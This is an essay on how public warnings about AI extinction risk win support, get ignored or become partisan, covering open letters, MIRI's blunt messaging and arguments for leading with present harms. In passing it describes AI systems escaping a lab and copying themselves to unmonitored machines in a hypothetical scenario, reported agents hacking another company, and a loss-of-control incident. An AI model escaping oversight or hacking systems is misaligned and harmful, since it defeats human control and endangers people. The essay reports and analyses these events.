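# Warning the public about AI risk: how warnings win support, get ignored or become party weapons

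## What a public warning about AI is meant to achieve, and how it can fail

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence. It includes present harms (fraud, lost jobs, biased decisions, chatbots that hurt children) and catastrophes that have not happened. An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could kill all or most people, or permanently take control from them. Such warnings mostly concern superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Several leading companies aim to build it.

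Scientists, campaigners and AI company staff have warned the public about AI in open letters, books and interviews since the mid-2010s. Some people take their concerns only to officials, but few officials want to impose strict rules without public support, because the rules would cost powerful companies money and might slow a country in a race with its rivals. Those who warn the public therefore hope to create a mandate, meaning public support broad and strong enough that officials feel free, or obliged, to act.

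### From warning to policy

Building a mandate takes several steps. People have to hear the warning, believe it and make the problem a high priority. They then have to press officials by voting, writing, donating or protesting, and officials have to act. If any step fails, the warning isn't acted on, so a campaign can persuade most of the public and still get no law.

Sometimes the warning never reaches its audience. The head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that most people who organise AI summits or staff bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission have never had a conversation about catastrophic risk. This is one advocate's impression, in an essay that argues for funding more advocacy, but a count of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance supports it. About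 7% raised loss of control over AI, and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned extinction or anything comparable. Advocates sometimes leave out the risks deliberately. About ten civil society groups, most of which had earlier signed a call for "red lines" on AI, named no specific risk in a joint submission to an international consultation because they feared that officials would stop reading.

Other people hear a warning but do not believe it. When the AI company Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in 2026, CeSIA's head found that ministers' advisers considered only the danger to computer security, and some asked whether even that was hype.

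A warning can also fail less visibly, when people believe it but the issue has little salience, meaning they rank it low among the problems they want solved. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* compares American polls on belief and salience. In YouGov polls, the share of people who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and 43% were concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Yet when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, about 1% named AI. The pollsters and questions differed, and salience has risen since, but it is hard to attribute so wide a gap to wording. A politician who reads these polls would conclude that voters worry about AI but probably won't vote on it.

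People who rank the issue high still need a way to press officials, and they face organised competition. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Where nobody else is lobbying, a small effort can have a large effect. In Canada, one campaigner from the advocacy group ControlAI got a cross-party group of members of parliament to sign a statement on superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed.

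Officials may also agree with a warning and do nothing. Biosecurity specialists have long asked governments to make DNA manufacturers screen their orders for dangerous sequences. The US government's AI Action Plan mentions the measure, but screening is still not mandatory. According to the CeSIA essay, 40 members of the US Congress (about 7%) had publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. The essay counts only about three of them as seriously committed, and points to senators who had introduced bills.

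CeSIA's head concludes that advocates should focus on the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs decide policy. Bypassing the public this way may well be faster, but it makes the policy depend on the convictions of a few people who can lose office.

### When belief follows party

A warning can also fail when every step works, but only for one party's supporters. Hardly anyone can check a claim about what future AI systems will do, so people rely on those they trust, and for many voters that includes politicians. Party leaders signal to their supporters what people like them believe. Such a signal, called a party cue, can raise concern on one side and lower it on the other at the same time. The mandate then comes from only part of the electorate, and a change of government can reverse whatever the mandate produced.

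Writers on AI often conflate three terms that describe stages or forms of this trouble. Politicisation means that an issue becomes a subject of political contest, whether or not it divides the parties. For example, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, together introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to have their most advanced systems tested for loss of control before release. Hawley did this while a Republican administration favoured the opposite approach. A campaign for new laws needs politicisation because politicians write the laws.

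Polarisation is the growth of a gap between the parties' supporters on a question. There was little sign of such a gap on oversight of AI companies in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, reported a US poll in its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Nearly 70% of all voters, and 70% of Republicans, called such oversight extremely or very important. If the Republican figure fell to 45% over the following years while the Democratic figure rose to 85%, that would be polarisation. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, if Republican voters came to give more weight to the cost of regulation and Democratic voters to the danger.

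Weaponisation means using or dismissing a warning for party advantage, with little regard for whether the warning is true. The accusation is serious because it concerns how a speaker treats the truth. In September 2026, after a wave of new warnings, President Donald Trump called AI risks a "hoax" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). A hypothetical Democratic counterpart would be a candidate who tells voters that a Republican opponent voted for human extinction by voting against an AI bill, without ever having asked whether the bill would make extinction less likely.

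Either speaker is weaponising the issue if their claim would change when the party advantage switched and the evidence stayed the same, but not when the evidence changed and the advantage stayed the same. Nobody can see motives, so this has to be judged from the speaker's record. A senator who warns of extinction while the other party holds the White House, then falls silent once a political ally takes office, fails the test. So does a senator who calls the danger invented until a rival's donor builds the model. Trump's dismissal is so sweeping that evidence could hardly change it, which counts against it, but one statement cannot show what he would say if the advantage were reversed.

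The test does not show whether the claim is true, because a warning can be sound or unsound however honest the person repeating it is.

Some people who take the danger seriously think they can avoid this failure by speaking more carefully. The policy writer Dean Ball has warned against negative polarisation, in which people adopt a position because their opponents hold the opposite one. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes that warning but adds that some opponents of AI safety try to provoke this reaction. He argues that staying silent because of them would let them set the rules.

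### The main appeals, 2015 to 2025

The earliest of the well-known letters was more a call for research than a warning to the public. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico and published it in January 2015. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) asked for research on how to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It did not use the word "extinction" and asked nothing of voters or governments. In an *AI FAQ* (2015), the institute wrote that nobody yet knew whether AI would turn out more like the internet or more like nuclear technology, and complained that alarmist media coverage was of little help. Signatories of the letter included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the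 leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Musk gave $10 million for such research, and the institute awarded about $7 million of it to 37 projects. The signatories' broad agreement did not last, and LeCun has since become one of the best-known sceptics of extinction warnings.

Eight years later the institute asked for much more. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. The letter also proposed new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, audits and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Because its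 opening warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control of civilisation, people signed it for quite different reasons.

No leading lab paused. The letter drew wide coverage and gave governments some sense of urgency, but it also gave critics a target. Within days, the institute tried to limit the damage by explaining in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on sale. Mowshowitz, who had declined to sign but was at first glad that the letter existed, now calls that reaction a mistake. By Mowshowitz's account, opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who raises AI risk, as though they all wanted a pause in 2023. That is one commentator's reading, and it is hard to say how many minds the mockery changed. But it describes a real drawback of specific, dated demands, which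 people remember after their moment has passed.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, took the opposite approach on 30 May 2023 and published a single sentence. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The statement asked for no law and no pause, which is presumably why the heads of AI companies could sign it. It made extinction a respectable topic, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, replied that his government was "looking very carefully at this". But it committed nobody to any particular step, and critics noticed that the executives went on building the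 technology.

By 2025 the most pessimistic campaigners wanted commitments. That September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had turned from technical research to warning the public, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they asked for a worldwide halt and provided a draft treaty. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Some reviewers thought it essential and others thought it silly. In a fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2025) reported that the two men's interviews had received millions of views and that several members of Congress had said the book valuably influenced their thinking. MIRI also wrote that how much of this would turn into action "remains to be seen", an admission that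 is more telling because an organisation asking for donations has every reason to report success.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The institute had clearly sought names from both parties. Signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, and the institute's list later passed 134,000.

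Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a poll that the institute released with the statement. In the poll, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the existing course of unregulated development. Tegmark claimed from this that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, which the poll does not show. The 64% is the safer figure, because the 95% covers everyone who did not endorse the status quo and may include people who would accept rapid development under some rules.

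Companies kept training stronger models, and the argument moved to what the signatories had asked for. Ball called the statement counterproductive. As Mowshowitz recounts the exchange, Ball argued that any enforceable version would need a global body with almost unchecked power, and did not see how research could proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had thought that clause was a concession to people like Ball. Tegmark replied that reformers called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to carry out. The two sides wanted different things from a public statement. Ball judged it as a policy, and it was incomplete as one. The institute says on the statement's website that it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures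 oppose a rush to superintelligence, so that each objector learns how many others there are.

### The views in dispute

Nearly everyone in this debate would tell the public something. MIRI and its allies want to say plainly that AI could cause extinction, because they think officials will not solve a problem nobody names. Other campaigners would start with harms that people already see, such as lost jobs and danger to children, and build a coalition from there. Both camps are divided over whether to keep AI out of party politics or fight elections on it. Critics of both camps think the alarm is exaggerated, useful mainly to the companies that sell AI, or a distraction from damage being done now.

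Some of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts. It is unclear whether an extinction warning persuades strangers better than a warning about jobs or puts them off, and whether worry about present harms grows into worry about catastrophe or replaces it. People may or may not discount the next warning if a predicted disaster fails to arrive. Campaigners may divide the parties over AI by making it an election issue, or the parties may divide anyway once enough money is at stake. It is also unclear how often public concern changes a vote or a law.

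## The case for telling the public plainly that AI could cause extinction

MIRI began its public campaign in early 2023 with a blunt article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI described its objective as "Shut it Down". It wants the major powers to halt the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) worldwide until people know how to build smarter-than-human machines safely.

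Several people advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and to stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can voice in politics without seeming extreme. The manager declined for three reasons. First, other organisations already take the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff privately agree with MIRI but publish a "watered-down version". Second, audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them. Third, MIRI is asking for so much that only "the full unvarnished message" could persuade anyone to grant it.

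The strategy included plans for a short book for general readers, which became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even people who never open the book get the warning from its title, but the title leaves out a condition. The full claim, quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Yudkowsky and Soares make the basic argument, tell a story of one way extinction could happen, and then discuss what to do. In the story, an AI escapes its lab, runs copies of itself on unmonitored machines and eventually releases a virus.

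*The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues at MIRI, makes the same case more briefly and independently of the book. It argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. It also argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy can still avert the catastrophe.

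The Center for AI Safety asks for much less, but its language has become blunter. By November 2026, its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from 2023 had a new title, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Yudkowsky has long disliked the phrase "AI risk". In a MIRI newsletter, he points out that nobody would talk of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth. The Future of Life Institute varies its tone. Its recent campaigns have names such as Protect What's Human, while a 2026 newsletter covering a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI had the headline "The most urgent warning shot yet".

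### A right to know

One argument for plain warnings is that people are entitled to know about grave dangers that others impose on them, whether or not the warnings work. Many people who build advanced AI believe it could kill everyone. Outsiders cannot easily discover this for themselves, so those who believe it should say so.

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, based the case for warning the public on consent when the institute launched an advertising campaign in November 2026. AI companies are racing to build superintelligence, Bourgon said in a statement quoted in *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), and "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, had already written that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. The post drew over 150 million views within two days, and Anthropic's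 head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with Coxon.

But experts differ in what they fear and how much, and if the public has a right to know what they think, it also has a right to know that they disagree. People who see only the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book learn about only one end of the range of views. The argument therefore supports a message closer to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, with some account of how far experts disagree. Soares could accept this, since he asks other people to say what they believe, even if they disagree with him. The public would then hear the full range, provided the sceptics spoke up too.

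Consent also requires understanding, which MIRI's own advertisement does little to provide. As rcc points out, neither the video nor the campaign's website defines superintelligence, and the video doesn't explain why it would threaten everything people love. Viewers already think extinction is bad, but they don't know how AI could cause it. Another commenter thought the advertisement was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea. That may be true, but it is a reason to think the advertisement could mobilise people who are already worried, and weak evidence that it informs everyone else.

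### Softened warnings and weak laws

MIRI's second argument is about what legislators do with a warning. It has four steps:

1. Only a worldwide halt, or something about as drastic, will stop a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals are not those its makers intended) from killing everyone.
2. Legislators form coalitions by trading concessions, and this would grind a drastic law down until it no longer worked.
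3. They will refuse to trade only if they understand that the technology would kill everyone, "including their children".
4. A softened warning does not give them that understanding.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares applies this to SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. He advised friends who were drafting it to be far more explicit about extinction and to ask for strong rules. They wrote something milder, the legislature weakened it further, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been weakened a little more, but Soares blames its mildness. He cites Ted Cruz, who warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the existing tech companies. Both were treating AI as an ordinary industry. Soares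 thinks the bill invited this, because people who thought everyone was going to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and listeners notice something "fishy" when a request does not fit the stated fear.

Soares admits that the episode fits both readings and so doesn't show which is right. A third possibility is that Cruz and Vance understood the extinction claim but didn't believe it, or cared more about China. Blunter wording would not have helped in either case.

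The argument also depends heavily on its first step. Somebody who thinks that mandatory testing would remove half the danger has good reason to accept a compromise that secures it. MIRI's technical governance team compared four ways the world might govern AI and found that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe, but the team already favoured a halt. MIRI's 2024 strategy also makes a smaller request, that governments and companies install an "off-switch", meaning the international controls on computing power that would let them stop development later if they chose to. This request gained a powerful supporter in June 2026, when Anthropic came out in favour of having some way to slow frontier development or halt it for a time, as MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports. MIRI responded by urging its readers to ask their representatives for a full halt.

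### Why insiders wait for one another

The Center for AI Safety gives a different reason for speaking publicly. It says that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that its statement is meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures share that concern. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Future of Life Institute gave the same purpose for its 2025 statement.

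Suppose three senators, Adams, Baker and Clark, all privately fear extinction from AI. Each would back a strict bill if both of the others did, but would look like a crank backing it alone. None of them knows what the others think, so all three keep quiet. Then an aide tells each senator, in confidence, that the other two are worried. Now all three know that everyone is worried, but Adams cannot tell whether Baker has heard about Clark. If Baker hasn't, Baker will expect to stand alone and keep quiet, and Adams would lack the support he needs. Baker and Clark reason the same way, so the bill still has no supporters. If all three instead sign one published statement, each knows that the others have seen all the names, and can expect them to back the bill.

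Small doubts are enough to keep people silent. Suppose Adams gains one point if both colleagues join in speaking up, but loses three if they don't both join. Speaking up is then worthwhile only if the chance that both will join is above 75%. If Adams thinks each is 80% likely to join, independently of the other, the chance that both join is 64%, so Adams says nothing. Common knowledge makes joint action possible but does not guarantee it. Even after signing, the senators might all stay silent because each expects the others to lose their nerve.

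Soares has anecdotes consistent with this. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and their boldest warning was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and that this could start in as little as three years. Several members of Congress praised the book to Soares before publication, but none would endorse it publicly. Some of his critics suspect that such officials are telling supporters what they want to hear, which is hard to rule out because Soares cannot share most of the details.

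In 2026 more people spoke up. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January. In April Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a forum on the existential threat of AI, where he complained that there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate. After Coxon resigned, more than a thousand AI company employees and some chief executives called for a possible slowdown of the industry. This looks like the pattern the theory predicts, in which one person speaks and others find it safer to follow. But AI agents from OpenAI had hacked another company in July, which gave insiders new reasons both to worry and to speak. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he *now* saw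 "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, which sounds more like he had raised his estimate than like he was breaking a long silence.

The argument also assumes that many people are worried but silent. If few people are worried, a public headcount will reveal that. Most of the AI workers and elected officials whom MIRI approached about the book declined to comment, and they may have privately agreed with it or been indifferent. The senators in the example had already agreed on a bill, whereas people who sign a sentence about extinction have agreed only that the problem matters.

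The effect also may not last. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties after the 2023 letters, and talk of extinction faded.

### Candour, trust and overconfidence

MIRI's remaining argument is that plain speech earns trust. Soares argues that people pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so those who present the danger as a shameful fringe belief teach their listeners to see it that way. Carefully tested messages also lose trust, because audiences can tell they have been tested. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Book Review* that MIRI thinks the public is sick of "focus-group-tested" language and might rise up against AI if someone made the case clearly. MIRI accepts that people may discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, but expects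 its reputation for straight talk to be worth more later.

Soares's best evidence is the response to advance copies of the book. MIRI approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. People only distantly connected to the authors, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, also responded well. The SB 1047 drafter admitted that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what Washington would tolerate. These results are encouraging for MIRI, but nobody sent a milder book to a similar group for comparison, and famous strangers such as Barack Obama mostly did not reply. The drafter also noted that even if courage worked in 2025, that would not prove it would have worked in 2023.

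A speaker can be candid and still badly overconfident. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". A failed forecast like that damages a blunt speaker's credibility more than a cautious one's, because the blunt speaker didn't hedge. Shariatmadari also acknowledges that someone can be overconfident and a serial predictor of doom and still be right. Kraus (2025) objects to the argument more directly in a review titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, go further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer and, as their title implies, they doubt that any observation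 could count against its story of doom.

Yudkowsky and Soares can now cite events as evidence. Soares told the podcaster Nicholas Thompson that he took hope from the July hack, which publicly demonstrated part of his case and apparently did no permanent damage. The hack supports the claim that AI systems can pursue aims their makers did not intend. It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, the claim in their book's title.

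Soares explains his confidence by imagining a chess game against Magnus Carlsen. He is sure Carlsen would win, but doesn't know which piece would deliver checkmate. This is a good answer to people who demand to know exactly how AI would kill them. But everyone knows Carlsen is trying to win, while the dispute is about whether a superintelligence would be an opponent at all.

Soares distinguishes what a speaker says from how they say it. He uses "courage" to mean saying the alarming thing, and he concedes that seeming arrogant annoys people and can cause a backlash. The concession matters because a speaker who treats the danger as obvious can easily lose listeners who don't find it obvious.

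### Whether to quote a probability of doom

Many people who warn of extinction estimate its probability, often called p(doom). Yudkowsky told a reporter that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill them (The New York Times, 2025, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*). Soares thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance of superintelligent AI killing all humans at roughly 50%, and Hubinger puts it at more than 10% within ten years.

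These figures are so far apart partly because the speakers are answering different questions, though to an outsider they look like guesses. Irving's number is about what superintelligence would do, while Soares's also depends on how soon someone builds it. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence is 60% likely within ten years and 90% likely to kill everyone if it comes, and another thinks it is 20% likely and 50% lethal. The first will put the risk at 54% and the second at 10%, mostly because they disagree about timing.

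Even a single expert can give different estimates. Geoffrey Hinton has said that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10%. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. Bensinger and colleagues quote both numbers. A critic will take the gap as proof that the numbers are arbitrary, but MIRI could read it as an eminent scientist softening his warning for officials.

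Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects to the vagueness of the hazard as well as to the arithmetic. Benthall uses a standard formula in which risk is the hazard multiplied by the exposure (the value of what is in danger) and by the vulnerability of what is exposed. Extinction talk makes the exposure enormous by counting all future human lives, but it describes the hazard only as "AI", a term too vague to support any estimate. This complaint is fair for many short warnings but less fair for the longer ones. Yudkowsky and Soares specify superintelligence built with current methods, and Irving lists four skills that such a system would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents.

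Irving does not claim that 50% is exact, according to the summary of his *TIME* essay in *Media Monitor* (2026). He uses the figure to show that researchers have not settled the most basic questions about AI safety, and he expects these to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course. Listeners do learn more from a rough figure than from "serious risk", which they could take to mean one in a thousand or one in two. But the figure misleads them if they take it for a measurement. There is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, so each number summarises one person's judgement, and it is of little use unless that person also explains what event it refers to, over what period, and the reasons for it.

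### A danger without a remedy

A warning can also frighten people without giving them anything to do. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) faults Coxon for naming no project to shut down, no law to pass and no executive who should resign, and for publishing no documents. Forlini expected Coxon's post to create more anxiety than change, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz predicted that it would lead to "terrible policy". Forlini also credited Coxon with giving up Anthropic shares and making it easier for other researchers to speak without carrying the whole burden of proof. Coxon appealed mainly to fellow researchers, urging them to consider calling for different conditions, but gave the millions of other people who read the post nothing to do.

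The complaint would once have applied to MIRI too. On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that its new strategy was "death with dignity" because, he said, humanity was obviously not going to solve the problem. MIRI now offers a remedy with almost every warning. Its researchers have published a sample treaty to show that a worldwide halt is possible, and it uses its newsletters to ask readers to contact their representatives. Soares says of extinction, "I don't think it's inevitable".

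The scale of the remedy makes this case harder to argue. An ordinary reader can write to a legislator, but only governments can make the treaty, and enforcing it might require violence. Soares told Thompson that he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing superintelligence. That position is consistent with how countries treat nuclear programmes, but a listener who doubts the danger of AI will probably find the remedy more alarming.

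MIRI also widened its range of subjects in June 2026, when it announced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes these subjects will attract people who have never thought about extinction and make them more willing to hear about the long-term danger. Its writers still say what they think, so the approach is compatible with candour, but MIRI is accepting that it need not start with its most frightening belief.

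## The case for starting with harms people already see

Some people who share MIRI's fear would leave extinction out of the opening appeal. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue this at length in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. They accept that AI could kill everyone, but say that three years of warning about it had produced no mass movement. They think worries about jobs and children could produce one.

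Trippenbach and colleagues base their case partly on Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" remained near zero until August 2025, when news spread of the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. This is weak evidence, as the researchers admit, because people look up a shocking death for many reasons besides wanting a law. The group also tested 18 messages, and extinction was the least persuasive of six themes.

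The polling evidence is unclear. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Seismic's 2025 survey, among others, as evidence that concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60%. A technology founder's 2026 essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, cites Seismic's five-country survey as evidence that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Steady concern would mean that extinction warnings had little effect, while such a steep fall might mean they put people off. Both claims predate the response to Coxon's resignation in September 2026.

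### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid extinction warnings partly because they avoid reminders of death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that people manage their fear of death by belonging to a culture that will outlast them. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about dental pain. After a few minutes' distraction, everyone rates an essay that criticises their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will defend their country and judge the essayist more harshly. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will catch people's attention and then make them defensive.

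The theory has a long record of positive results, but many of them have not held up. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), Klein, Cook and colleagues could not reproduce a classic finding under any conditions, in a study of 2,220 participants at 21 laboratories. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, reported five more failures. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, found support across 22 laboratories for the theory's first step, that writing about death brings death-related words to mind. The next step, from thinking about death to defending one's culture, is in doubt.

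In one study close to the AI question, Treger and colleagues asked 47 people to write about all human life suddenly ending. Their ratings of the essayist were similar to those from people who had written about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family. A secondary analysis gave tentative evidence that thinking about the end of the world made people harsher than thinking about their own death, but the group was small and the researchers ran many analyses.

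Even a reliable effect would be hard to apply to AI. The experiments measure how people judge a critic of their country, not whether they will read about AI or sign a petition. People who already distrust technology companies might defend that distrust by becoming more hostile to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence on AI, but suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that engaged readily. After a talk and a two-sided conversation, the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But everyone there had chosen to attend, so the audience probably left out the people most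 inclined to avoid the subject.

The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. If 1,000 people have a virus and the number doubles every three days, 32,000 will have it after 15 days. Someone who expects another 1,000 cases every three days will predict 6,000. Trippenbach and colleagues think the same mistake makes scenarios of rapidly self-improving AI feel unrealistic.

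The bias is well established. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of Covid cases on each of the previous five days. On average, they underestimated the growth by 46%. A three-sentence explanation reduced the error in a second experiment, and having people work out future cases in three-day steps reduced it in a third. Both methods also increased support for social distancing. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) got similar results with German students in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*.

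If a few sentences can correct the mistake, campaigners have more reason to explain growth better than to drop the subject. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* suggests a way to do this, since people make smaller errors when they hear how long a number takes to double than when they hear its daily growth rate. But AI is a harder case than Covid because experts dispute whether AI would improve itself exponentially, so a reader who rejects such a scenario may understand the arithmetic and doubt the premise. The bias would also lead people to underestimate future job losses, a harm Trippenbach and colleagues want to emphasise.

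Their third explanation is that people engage less with dangers that have no link to their own lives. They cite the self-reference effect, a finding about memory. *The self-reference effect as a behavioral indicator of identity disturbances* describes the original 1977 experiment, in which people remembered more adjectives when they had considered whether each word described them than when they had looked for a synonym or checked for capital letters. The effect is reliable, but remembering a word is very different from joining a campaign.

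Climate research offers closer evidence. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people and found that stressing social relevance worked best at getting them to share news articles. Researchers disagree about whether making climate change feel closer helps. According to *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, some reviews doubt it, but in a study of 63 countries this approach was better than ten others at convincing people that climate change threatens society. On balance, the third explanation is the most plausible. But it concerns how to present a danger, and a campaigner could apply it by asking parents to picture their own children in a world that humans no longer control.

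### The Day After

*The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for this argument. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that succeeded in drawing public attention to an issue, although its subject was mass death. They argue in a footnote that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983. Viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. AI takeover has no such precedent, and people know it mainly from films such as *The Terminator*.

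This reply answers the objection to their third explanation but counts against the first. If reminders of death make people defensive, vivid memories of burning cities should have made the film less effective. The reply also implies that the public could become receptive to extinction warnings after a serious AI accident, or perhaps after smaller ones. The hack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave people a real event to picture, though it was far less destructive than the bombing of Hiroshima.

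### AI as part of a wider grievance

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that most people see AI as one of several forces that make life less secure, rather than as a separate problem, and that those who feel "the system" works against them see AI as part of it. Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and women and people on lower incomes worried more about AI. A separate survey by the communications firm Edelman found that poorer people trust institutions less and feel more aggrieved.

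Other evidence supports this. American focus groups talked about respect and being replaceable when unemployment was only 4.2%. Europeans, who generally have stronger protection at work, were more positive about AI in the workplace. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that voters of both parties connect AI with weaker job security and greater corporate power. The worry about jobs has also lasted. In a March 2026 poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

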